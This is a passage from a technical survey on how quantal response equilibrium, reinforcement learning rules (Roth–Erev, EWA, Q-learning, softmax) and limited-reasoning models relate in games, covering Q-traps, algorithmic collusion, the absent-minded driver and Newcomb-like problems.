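*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) defined *agent QRE* for interactions with several steps. Agent QRE treats each decision point as if a separate agent were choosing there. The formula is the same, but the payoff of a move is now its average payoff if everyone, including the player herself, chooses noisily from then on. She therefore correctly accounts for her own later mistakes.

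In the example game, the calculation starts at the second choice. At λ = 0.1, the player takes a with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. L is then worth 20 × 0.881 − 10 = 7.62 and R is worth 2, so she takes L with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.562)) = 0.637.

| Precision | Probability of a | Worth of L | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.497 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 7.62 | 0.637 |
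| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 10.00 | 0.982 |

At a precision of 0.01, the player is so likely to take b that R is the better first move, and she chooses R slightly more often than L. Above a precision of about 0.02, L is better. Agent QRE does not specify how she knows that L is worth 7.62. She could work it out from the tree or have learned it from experience, so agent QRE's good fit to her choices is not evidence that she plans.

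The predictions depend on how the modeller describes the game. Suppose the player chooses among three complete plans: R, L then a, and L then b. At λ = 0.1, the logit formula gives a probability of 0.716 that the chosen plan starts with L. If the modeller splits R into "R, but a if I ever got there" and "R, but b if I ever got there", that probability drops to 0.558 because R now has two entries. Standard game theory treats the two descriptions as equivalent, but McKelvey and Palfrey point out that agent QRE systematically violates this equivalence.

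*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant that multiplies the payoffs at each decision point by the probability that the other players' choices allow play to reach it. This makes the model easier to combine with fast game-solving algorithms, but it also makes choices noisier at points that the other players rarely let play reach. If they let play reach a choice between 10 and −10 only a tenth of the time, a player with λ = 0.1 would pick the 10 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.881.

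### Reinforcement and payoffs not received

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a simple reinforcement model of how people learn in games. Each action x has a *propensity* q(x), and the player chooses it with probability

P(x) = q(x) / Σ q(y).

After taking action x and receiving payoff r, the player adds r to q(x), her propensity to take x, and leaves her other propensities unchanged. A later version adds forgetting and experimentation. Every propensity first shrinks by a fraction f. The player then subtracts the lowest possible payoff from the one she received, adds a share 1 − e of the difference to the propensity for the action she took, and divides the remaining share e among the propensities for the other actions.

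Propensities are totals, so they reflect how often the player has taken an action as well as the size of its payoffs. If one action has given a payoff of 12 on each of 50 plays and another has given 20 on each of five, their totals are 600 and 100, and the player is six times as likely to choose the worse one. Learning also slows as the totals grow. Without forgetting, a payoff of 20 changes the odds a lot when the propensities are 12 and 12, but hardly at all when they are 750 and 750.

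Under the Luce ratio rule, an old idea in psychology, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to a positive number assigned to it. Goeree and colleagues point out that the rule fails for negative payoffs and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the choice probabilities. Softmax has neither problem, since it works with negative numbers and depends only on the differences between values.

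Roth and Erev's players, like most in the early economic work on reinforcement, reinforce complete strategies. This helps in the example game because the −10 from L and b counts only against that plan, not against L and a. Jehiel and Samet object that reinforcing complete strategies can't work in larger trees. Chess, for example, has more strategies than the universe has particles. They therefore attach values to moves instead.

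*Experience-weighted attraction* (EWA), from Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, can also give credit to actions that the player did not take. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, set out its parameters. For a player with long experience, the attraction Q(x) of each action changes after every round by

Q(x) ← φQ(x) + [1 − φ(1 − κ)] × [δ + (1 − δ)I(x)] × π(x).

Here π(x) is the payoff that x earned, or would have earned given what the others did. I(x) is 1 if she took x and 0 otherwise. She then chooses by softmax with precision λ.

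| Parameter | What it controls | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | How much of the old attraction survives each round | Only the latest round counts | Old attractions do not fade |
| δ | Credit for payoffs she could have had | Only the action taken gets credit | Every action gets full credit |
| κ | Whether attractions are averages or totals | Averages | Totals |
| λ | How sharply choice favours higher attractions | Random choice | Moderate sharpness; it has no upper limit |

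New players also have starting attractions and an experience weight N, which is updated each round by N ← φ(1 − κ)N + 1 and determines how much weight a new payoff gets. The formula above applies once N has settled. With φ = 1 and κ = 0, N never settles because it rises by 1 every round, so each new payoff gets less weight than the one before.

The parameter δ can reverse what a player learns from the same round. Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, with φ = 0.9, κ = 0 and both attractions at 0. Each player received 3 and would have received 5 by defecting, so the attraction of cooperation rises to 0.3 and that of defection to 0.5δ. The round therefore makes her more inclined to cooperate if δ is below 0.6 and more inclined to defect if it is above 0.6. Jehiel argues that the right model depends on the feedback players get. He favors reinforcement if they mainly see their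 own payoffs, and beliefs about opponents if they mainly see what others do.

None of these rules includes a forecast of how the current action will affect later rounds. The player acts as if actions that did well, or would have done well, will do so again.

### Limited reasoning about other players

In a *level-k* model, players do predict what others will do, but they underestimate how much the others think. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, usually at random. A level-1 player takes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player takes the best reply to level 1, and so on:

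choice at level k = the x that maximises u(x, choices at level k − 1).

The standard illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50, so level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8. The limit of this sequence is the Nash equilibrium, where everyone picks 0. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, a level-k player expects opponents from a mixture of all lower levels, not only the level just below.

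Jehiel uses a three-turn game to show how these models work in a tree. Player 1 moves on turns 1 and 3, and player 2 moves on turn 2. On each turn, the player either takes, which ends the game, or passes.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes on turn 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes on turn 2 | 8/3 | 2 |
| Player 1 takes on turn 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 passes on turn 3 | 0 | 4 |

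By backward induction, player 1 would take on turn 3, so player 2 takes on turn 2 and gets 2. A level-1 player 2 expects a random choice on turn 3, so she values passing at (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and passes. A level-2 player 2 expects player 1 to take on turn 3, so she takes.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a dynamic cognitive hierarchy, in which players revise their beliefs about one another's levels as the game unfolds. For example, a level-2 player 2 might start by believing that 78% of player 1s are level 0 and the rest level 1. Level 0 passes on turn 1 half the time and level 1 always does, so after seeing a pass she lowers her estimate of the level-0 share to 64%. The chance of a second pass is half of that, or 32%. Passing is then worth 1.96 to her, which is less than taking, so she takes.

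Now suppose both players write down a complete plan in advance. Player 1 can take at once, pass and then take, or pass twice. A level-0 player choosing among these at random passes on turn 1 two-thirds of the time. A first pass is now weaker evidence against level 0, so player 2's estimate that player 1 is level 0 drops only to 70%. Passing is then worth 2.05 to player 2, so she passes. Hu and colleagues' model therefore predicts that players will take earlier when they move turn by turn than when they plan in advance. As with agent QRE, the prediction depends on how many options the player sees at once.

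### Short horizons and broad categories

Jehiel's *limited-foresight equilibrium* describes players who correctly predict the next few steps and predict nothing beyond them. In his example, a player makes up to three choices in sequence and receives a payoff after each one. On the first choice, Down yields 1 and ends the game, while Up yields 0 and continues it. On the second choice, Up yields 2 but limits the third payoff to −0.5 or −1, while Down yields 0 and makes the third payoff 2 or −1.

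A full planner goes Up, then Down, and collects 2 at the end. A player who sees one choice ahead would make the same second and third choices, and she expects from experience to go Down at the second. But at the first choice she can't predict the third, so she gives its two payoffs equal weight and values Up at 0 + 0 + (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. She values Down at 1, so she goes Down.

In an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, players consider all the relevant turns but group some of them together, and they know only how others behave on average across each group. Suppose player 2 in the three-turn game groups player 1's first and third turns together. Player 1 passes on turn 1 and takes on turn 3, so player 2 has seen passing half the time. She values passing at 2.5, as a level-1 player does, and passes. She then gets 1, although taking would have given her 2.

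More experience of this kind does not correct her mistake, because her average is accurate. If she switched to taking, she would see player 1 only on turn 1, where he always passes. She would then expect him to pass on turn 3 too, value passing at 4, and switch back. The level-1 player makes the same choice because she expects a random move on turn 3. If the level-1 player kept a separate record of that turn, she would see player 1 take every time and would start taking. An observer couldn't distinguish the two players from a single round, but might from a long series.

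In models of level-k reasoning, limited foresight and analogy-based expectations, the player predicts what will follow her action, so these are models of limited planning. Players in the valuation, Roth–Erev and EWA models make no such prediction.

### Where the formulas match

Softmax choice and logit response use the same formula, though softmax is usually written with a *temperature* T, which is 1/λ. For a single decision, the only difference is that softmax uses a learner's stored values, while QRE uses correct expected payoffs. Garrido-Merchán therefore describes QRE as the fixed point of softmax self-play, in which agents learn against one another at a constant temperature. If each agent's stored values are correct for the policies those values produce, the policies form a QRE.

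In a game tree, the match between theory and learning rule depends on how the learner values later choices. Q-learning ignores the player's later mistakes, but SARSA and averaging account for them. As a result, a softmax player using SARSA or averaging approaches agent QRE in the example game.

The *soft Bellman equation*, used in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, gives yet another value. An agent of this kind earns a bonus for behaving randomly, equal to the entropy of its action probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) divided by λ. Garrido-Merchán shows that for one agent making one decision, softmax is exactly the policy that maximises average reward plus this bonus. Over several steps, the value of a state is

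V(s) = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λ[r(s, x) + γV(s′)]),

where the sum runs over the actions x, and s′ is the state that x leads to.

| How the player values L | Worth of L, λ = 0.1 | Probability of L, λ = 0.1 | Worth of L, λ = 0.01 | Probability of L, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent QRE, SARSA or averaging | 7.62 | 0.637 | 1.00 | 0.497 |
| Q-learning | 10 | 0.690 | 10 | 0.520 |
| Soft Bellman equation | 11.27 | 0.716 | 69.81 | 0.663 |

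At λ = 0.01, nearly all of the soft value of L is the bonus for choosing randomly between a and b. R gets no such bonus because it leads to no second choice. The soft Bellman equation therefore makes L almost twice as likely as R, while agent QRE makes R slightly likelier than L. Applying the logit formula to the list of three complete plans gives the same probabilities as the soft Bellman equation. In a multi-step game, a softmax agent that learns soft values thus corresponds exactly to logit QRE over complete plans rather than to agent QRE.

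The match extends to how behaviour changes during learning. Kianercy and Galstyan (2018), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, study agents that use softmax (also called Boltzmann) choice in a repeated single-stage game. The values follow

Q(x) ← Q(x) + α[r(x) − Q(x)].

If the steps are very small, each value moves continuously at the rate α[r(x) − Q(x)]. Softmax links values to probabilities: the difference between two actions' values is T times the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Substituting this, and measuring time in units of T/α, gives the rate at which the probability p(x) changes:

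(rate of change of p(x)) / p(x) = [r(x) − average reward] − T Σ p(y) ln(p(x)/p(y)).

The part in square brackets is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to model populations in which types that do better than average become more common. The remaining term comes from the entropy of the policy and pulls the probabilities back towards equality. The two parts balance, and the policy stops changing, when p(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)/T). *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) shows that the points where every player's policy stops changing, with every action still in use, are exactly the game's QRE.

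The derivation assumes that each agent tries its actions many times between policy changes, so that it updates all its action values at the same rate. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it just took, so the values of rarely used actions lag behind. Kianercy and Galstyan note that the equation still holds if the agent uses larger update steps for rarer actions.

EWA contains this learning rule as a special case. With κ = 0, δ = 1 and φ = 1 − α, the EWA formula becomes Q(x) ← (1 − α)Q(x) + απ(x), which is the update above with the payoffs of all actions known. With δ = 0 the two rules differ slightly. EWA shrinks the attractions of unused actions towards zero, whereas Q-learning leaves their values unchanged. This matters because, if all payoffs are negative, an EWA player's attraction to an action rises when the player doesn't take it.

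Level-k matches learning rules less closely. An agent trained until it plays the best reply to a fixed random opponent is at level 1, and one trained the same way against that agent is at level 2. Garrido-Merchán also argues that independent learners get no further than the first round of strategic reasoning, because each sees only its own rewards. This can't be true in general, since the players in Jehiel and Samet's fourth theorem also see only their own payoffs and still reach the solution of the whole tree.

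### Where the match stops

A QRE player has correct values but makes random errors in choosing, whereas a learner may follow its values exactly and still do badly because the values are wrong. The player who recorded −10 for L after one unlucky round takes R every time. Logit agent QRE cannot reproduce this at any precision, because the probability of R in the example game never exceeds about 0.503. An analyst who fitted a precision to her play would conclude that she was choosing almost at random, although she is perfectly consistent.

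Values can also be wrong because the learner uses one value for several situations, as large systems have to. Jehiel calls the resting point of such learning a *valuation equilibrium*. Suppose that player 1 in the three-turn game keeps a single value for passing on turns 1 and 3, but a separate value for taking on each turn. In the only equilibrium, player 2 passes half the time, and player 1 always passes on turn 1 and passes a third of the time on turn 3. Every play then includes a pass by player 1, so his value for passing is his average payoff over all plays. He gets 8/3 half the time, 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2, the same as his value for taking on turn 3. He is therefore indifferent between passing and taking on turn 3, although passing there always gives him 0.

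Logit choice could produce the same one-third on turn 3 at a precision of about 0.35. But given how player 2 behaves, player 1 would then also take on turn 1 about 26% of the time, for a payoff of −1, which the player with the shared value never does. Noise causes errors wherever the stakes are low relative to the precision, while shared values cause them where the learner has grouped unlike situations together.

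Epsilon-greedy errors fit QRE poorly for a different reason, which is that the chance of an error doesn't depend on how much payoff it loses. In the example game, ε = 0.238 makes the player take b as often as agent QRE does at λ = 0.1, so L is worth 7.62 in both cases. But the epsilon-greedy player takes R only 12% of the time, compared with 36% under agent QRE.

Game theorists have separate equilibrium concepts for these two kinds of error. A *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium survives some pattern of very small mistakes, and a *proper* equilibrium survives mistakes that are much rarer when they reduce the payoff more. Garrido-Merchán links epsilon-greedy exploration to the first concept and softmax to the second. Even a tiny error rate can eliminate an equilibrium. In his example, two players each have a safe and a risky action, and both earn 1 unless both take the risky one, when they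 earn 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for one player to take the risky action and the other the safe one. But if the safe player slips 1% of the time, the risky action earns 0.99 and the safe one earns 1, so the risky player would do better to switch.

Standard EWA learns about the actions available in one round, which limits it in repeated games. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the player first defects, and then defects forever. With a discount factor of 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, while defecting from now on is worth 5 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5. After every cooperative round, an EWA player with δ = 1 credits defection with 5 and cooperation with 3, which are the correct payoffs for that round but leave out the opponent's reaction. At a high precision she soon defects, and she earns at most 1 in each later round.

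A modeller could give EWA whole repeated-game strategies as its options. The player would then have to know what each unused strategy would have earned, which requires predicting how the opponent would have responded to it. A Q-learner can store a separate value for each action after each kind of previous round, so it can learn from experience that defection leads to worse rounds later.

The equilibrium may also fail to describe learners because they never reach it. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the Q-learning equation converges exponentially fast to a unique QRE in a large class of competitive games if every player explores. In these games, pairs of players in a network play against each other, and the suitably weighted payoffs of all players sum to zero. If some players do not explore, the policies can cycle forever.

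Outside competitive games, the outcome may depend on where learning starts. Kianercy and Galstyan show that two exploring players with two actions each always settle, but a game can have up to three QRE. Suppose that both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. At temperatures above 0.5, the only QRE is random choice. At a temperature of 1/3, there are two more, one for each action, in which each player chooses that action with probability 0.93. Learning then ends at one of these two, and QRE alone does not predict which. When the players explore at different rates, extra resting points can appear even in some games with a single Nash equilibrium.

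With many actions, learning may not settle. Galla and Farmer simulated EWA players with δ = 1 and κ = 1 in two-player games with 50 actions per player and randomly drawn payoffs. At any resting point of this rule, attractions equal payoffs divided by α = 1 − φ, so the point is a QRE with precision λ/α. The players often failed to reach one. Their policies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, the policies cycled or moved chaotically. In one chaotic run, an action's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts in which the player took it often.

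Games with random payoffs are only a rough model of real games, whose structure may make them easier to learn, and Galla and Farmer fixed two of the four EWA parameters. But each player knew what every action would have earned and updated on the opponent's exact probabilities instead of on sampled actions, so sampling noise did not cause the instability.

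## Theory of learners whose own behaviour changes what they face

Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes that the average reward for taking an action in a given state, and the probability of reaching each next state, stay the same. A stored value then estimates a fixed quantity, and more experience improves the estimate. The assumption fails if other agents react to the learner in ways that its states leave out, if the learner can't tell two situations apart, or if rewards depend on its whole policy as well as on the action it takes. In all these cases, acting on a value changes the quantity it is meant to estimate.

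### Q-traps

In *Learned Collusion*, the economist Olivier Compte has a Q-learner play against an opponent that follows a noisy version of tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. While the opponent is cooperating, its chance of switching to defection each round is 1% if the learner cooperates and 5% if the learner defects. Once defecting, it has a 5% chance per round of returning to cooperation, but only if the learner cooperates. In one version, the learner gets 2 when both cooperate, −0.5 when it cooperates alone, and 1 whenever it defects.

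A learner that always cooperated would face a cooperating opponent five-sixths of the time and average a payoff of 1.58 per round, compared with 1 for always defecting. But Compte's learner stores only one value for each action and does not track what the opponent is currently doing.

Suppose both have been defecting for a long time. The learner's value for defection has settled at 1 per round, and it gets −0.5 when it tries cooperation, so defection seems better. With ε = 0.1, the learner cooperates in 5% of rounds, and each attempt has a 5% chance of making the opponent cooperate again, which therefore happens about once in 400 rounds. The opponent then cooperates for about 21 rounds, during which the learner tries cooperation about once. With α = 0.1, the value of cooperation would need nine such trials to overtake that of defection. Compte calls this a *Q-trap*, in which the action the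 learner continues to value most is the one that keeps it in the poor state.

More exploration and faster learning help the learner get out of defection, but they also make it abandon cooperation sooner when the opponent next defects. Compte tried twelve combinations of ε and α and measured payoffs over the last 80,000 of 100,000 rounds. The averages ranged from 0.88 to 1.05, about what the learner would get by always defecting. When the payoff for cooperating alone was 0.5 instead of −0.5, the averages rose to between 1.22 and 1.45, out of a possible 1.75.

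The trap depends on what the learner leaves out of its state. If the learner kept separate values for each of the opponent's two modes, the game would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning would find the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, that policy is to cooperate in both modes. While the opponent is defecting, steady cooperation is worth 1.28 per round and steady defection is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, steady cooperation while the opponent is defecting is worth only 0.61 per round, so even a learner that could see the opponent's mode would keep defecting.

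### Why a biased rule can pay

Two Q-learners can get stuck in mutual defection. Compte gives them a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5. When both are defecting, a player who tries cooperating gets a lower payoff and raises the other's value for defection. They escape only if they happen to cooperate at the same time often enough to raise both players' values for cooperation. With α = 0.1, none of the simulated pairs did so within 10,000 rounds. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, 92% did, but their cooperation didn't last.

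Cooperation breaks down in stages. After a period of cooperation, each player has high values for both actions. When one player defects, these values start to fall. Each player lowers only the value of the action it takes, so the ranking of its two actions keeps flipping, and the players switch rapidly between cooperating and defecting. If both soon cooperate again, the values recover. Otherwise the values sink towards 1 and the players are trapped.

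Compte's biased rule adds a fixed bonus b to cooperation when the player chooses. The player cooperates if

Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect),

and updates its values as before. With accurate values, such a bonus could only make its choices worse. Here the values are often nearly equal and out of date, and the bonus tips close decisions towards cooperation, which helps both players recover before their values sink.

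| Bonus of player 1 | Bonus of player 2 | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Average payoff of player 1 | Average payoff of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

A player with no concern for its partner therefore gains by adopting a small bonus, even if the partner has none. But a player with a large bonus can be exploited. When one player uses a bonus of 0.08 and the other uses 0, the first cooperates while the other does not in half of all rounds. When both players used 0.04, or both used 0.06, neither could gain by switching to any other bonus Compte tried.

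The result also held when payoffs were random. When each player's payoffs varied independently, unbiased pairs averaged 1.12 and pairs with bonuses of 0.04 averaged 1.56. But the incentive can disappear if traps are shallow. When cooperating alone had a payoff of 0.5 and play lasted 100,000 rounds, the only equilibrium had no bonus. A designer, or a slower learning process that compares long runs of play, also has to find the right bonus.

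### Which repeated-game outcomes learners can reach

Learners that remember recent rounds can make cooperation depend on what the other player did. Game theory's *folk theorem* concerns players who do this deliberately. If they are patient enough, they can sustain almost any payoffs possible in the game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Each player complies because deviating would bring punishment later.

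*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for Q-learners. Each learner uses the record of the last few rounds as its state and independently updates a table of action values. For any payoffs in the folk theorem's range, patient players have a finite-memory equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to those. If the learners' tables start close enough to the values for that equilibrium and their step sizes are small enough, their greedy choices match the equilibrium in every round with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

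In Compte's prisoner's dilemma, the range includes payoffs of 2 for each player, payoffs barely above 1 for each, and unequal payoffs such as 2.1 for one and 1.5 for the other. The equilibrium must be *strict*, meaning that any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. Each player's best action is then clearly better than the alternatives after every recent history, so small errors in the stored values don't change any greedy choice. The range also allows only punishments that don't require randomising, since Q-learners generally can't learn those that do.

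The theorem is local, meaning that it identifies outcomes learners can keep once they are near them but does not give the probability that learners starting elsewhere will reach them. Defecting after every history is also a strict equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so learners that start near it can stay there. The range of outcomes that can persist is so wide that predicting which one learners will reach requires information about their starting values and the path of learning.

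Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend the result to a family of policy-gradient-type methods. These learners usually play the repeated game in separate episodes, and the discount factor is the probability that an episode continues for another round. They too can learn strict finite-memory equilibria with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

A few results predict the direction of learning. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners with a one-round memory can learn the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift if their starting values are optimistic enough. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies actor-critic learners, which use stored values to train a separate policy. He gives conditions under which competing firms learn, with positive probability, to keep output low in one state and punish each other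 with high output in another.

### The absent-minded driver

In the second kind of failure, two different situations look the same to the learner, and nobody reacts to what it does. The standard example, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, is a driver who passes two motorway exits on the way home. The exits look identical, and at each one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one. The driver scores 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for never leaving.

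Because the driver can't tell the exits apart, the same policy applies at both. Let p be the probability of continuing. The average payoff of a drive is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so the best policy the driver can fix in advance is a random one. Even a coin toss at each exit earns 1.25.

Now suppose a learner makes this drive many times and, for each action, averages the final payoffs over every visit on which it took that action. Per drive, it leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p and at the second with probability p(1 − p). Only the second earns anything, so the average for leaving is

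4p(1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − p)] = 4p/(1 + p).

It continues past the first exit with probability p, after which the drive pays 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p on average. It continues past the second with probability p², for a payoff of 1. The average for continuing is therefore

[p(4 − 3p) + p²] / (p + p²) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

| Probability of continuing | Average for leaving | Average for continuing | Average payoff of a drive |
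|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Near 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two averages are equal at p = 2/3, the best advance policy. This is because the slope of the drive's expected payoff, 4 − 6p, equals (1 + p) times the difference between the average value of continuing and the average value of leaving. When these are equal, the slope is zero, so no small change in p raises the payoff. Both averages are 1.6 there, more than the drive's expected payoff of 1.33, because drives that reach the second exit count twice in the averages and tend to have higher payoffs.

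No deterministic greedy choice is stable. If the learner almost always continues, leaving looks better because its rare exits average 2. If it almost always leaves, continuing looks better because it yields 4, while leaving yields 0. An epsilon-greedy learner with a small ε therefore keeps switching. Even if it favours continuing on two-thirds of its drives, it earns only about 0 or 1 on most of them, because a payoff of 4 requires two different actions on the same drive. A softmax learner can mix actions within a drive. At a precision of 10, its values and policy are consistent at p = 0.65, and it earns 1.332.

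This agreement between stored values and the best policy depends on averaging complete returns. If the learner bootstraps with no discounting, it updates the value of continuing past the first exit towards a value for the second exit, which is stored in the same table. Under Q-learning or SARSA, the two actions then have equal values at p = 1/3, where the average return per drive is 1, less than the learner would get by tossing a coin.

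### Rewards that depend on the policy

The driver's value for leaving depends on p because p determines how often an exit is the second one. An action's value can also depend on the agent's policy because someone else knows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

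*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) generalises Markov decision processes so that rewards and next states may depend directly on the agent's policy. In its example of self-driving cars, careful driving may be best on a given day, but people cut in front of the cars more often once they know the cars are always careful. The example is only partly Newcomb-like, since most of what happens on the road still depends on the car's actions rather than its policy.

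In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q with which the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. With smaller payoffs, the average rewards are

one box: 10q, and both boxes: 5 + 10q.

Whatever the probability q that the agent takes one box, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's average reward is 10q² + (1 − q)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

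Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it ever takes is among the best available to an agent following that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit and that its values become accurate if its policy settles. If some other action were better under the settled policy, the learner would eventually discover this and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the learner can settle on that, for a reward of 5, but not on taking one box, for a reward of 10. If the learner doesn't keep exploring forever, a weaker condition applies, and it can settle on one box if it never learns the reward for taking both.

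Some value-based learners can end up mostly taking one box without contradicting the theorem. One example is a learner that averages all past rewards for each option and takes its less favoured option 5% of the time. If it starts by favouring one box, it gets about 10 from that option and usually 15 when it occasionally takes both. Taking both soon has the higher average, so the learner switches. The predictor then usually leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner gets 5. This lowers its average for both boxes, while its average for one box stays near 10 because it rarely takes one box during this period, so it switches back. In the long run, it favours both boxes in only about 6% of rounds and earns about 9.5 per round. If it had started by favouring both boxes, it would have got 5, usually found nothing when it tried one box, and kept favouring both.

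The first learner does well because it updates only the option it takes. If it also updated the other option each round, using the payoff that option would have given, taking both boxes would stay 5 ahead and the learner would settle on it. Compte's learners rely on a similar lag in updating, and learners that update all their values at once are more likely to end up defecting.

A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to settle on one. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where it predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner that keeps exploring but becomes greedy in the limit can't settle on this policy.

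A softmax learner can find the right mixture of actions if it raises its precision slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version where the best policy is to choose one city, Aleppo, with probability 2/3. If the learner chooses Aleppo with probability q, its average reward is 20q − 15q², which is five times the absent-minded driver's formula. The softmax learners reliably found the right mixture when precision rose slowly, and often failed when it rose quickly.

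Adjusting slowly does not always lead a learner to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but learning pushes the policy away whenever it gets close. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never settle there. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities as the learner, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The learners kept moving between actions, and for the epsilon-greedy ones each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that these learners never settle.

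### Causal and evidential readings

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attributes the disagreement to which states of the world the agent uses to compare its actions. Causal decision theory requires these states to be causally independent of the action, while evidential decision theory requires them to be probabilistically independent of it. Both theories then recommend the action with the highest expected utility.

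On the causal reading, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the choice can't change that, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. On the evidential reading, the choice is evidence about what the box contains. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000, and one who takes both can expect $11,000.

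Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that those people were offered a better pair of boxes, and would have done better still by taking both. David Lewis objected that evidential reasoning amounts to managing the news, in that the agent picks an action because it would be a sign of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to cause that outcome.

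Trial-and-error learning seems to favour evidential decision theory. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats actions that were followed by high rewards. The agent's average reward for each action estimates the expected reward given that action, which is the quantity evidential decision theory maximises, and the agent needs no beliefs about what causes what.

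This is consistent with the ratifiability theorem because the two results concern different setups. If the predictor forecasts each actual choice with fixed accuracy, the average rewards approach $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which Q-learning takes one box. If the predictor knows only the agent's action probabilities, as in Bell and colleagues' version, the choice carries no further information about the box once the policy is fixed. An agent that averages rewards by action then finds taking both boxes better, but it would find always taking one box best if it averaged them by whole policy. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because others may be able to read a program's action probabilities from its code but not predict each random draw.

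A learner's success from taking one box does not settle the philosophical question. In a long series, today's choice can affect what the predictor expects tomorrow, so a causal reasoner who cares about later rounds may also take one box. The two theories disagree most clearly about a single choice with no future, which a learner cannot practise by trial and error.

When an overseer scores an agent by calculating the expected utility of its choice, and the agent maximises that score, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory instead of its own (Oesterheld, 2019). In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who reasons causally and doesn't look inside the opaque box would give taking both boxes a higher score, and a learner trained on those scores would take both.

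### What policy-gradient learning does instead

A policy-gradient learner doesn't have to choose greedily, and it can find the best policy for the absent-minded driver, though perhaps not in all these problems. REINFORCE counts the action at each exit separately, and its average update follows the full slope, 4 − 6p, so it moves towards p = 2/3.

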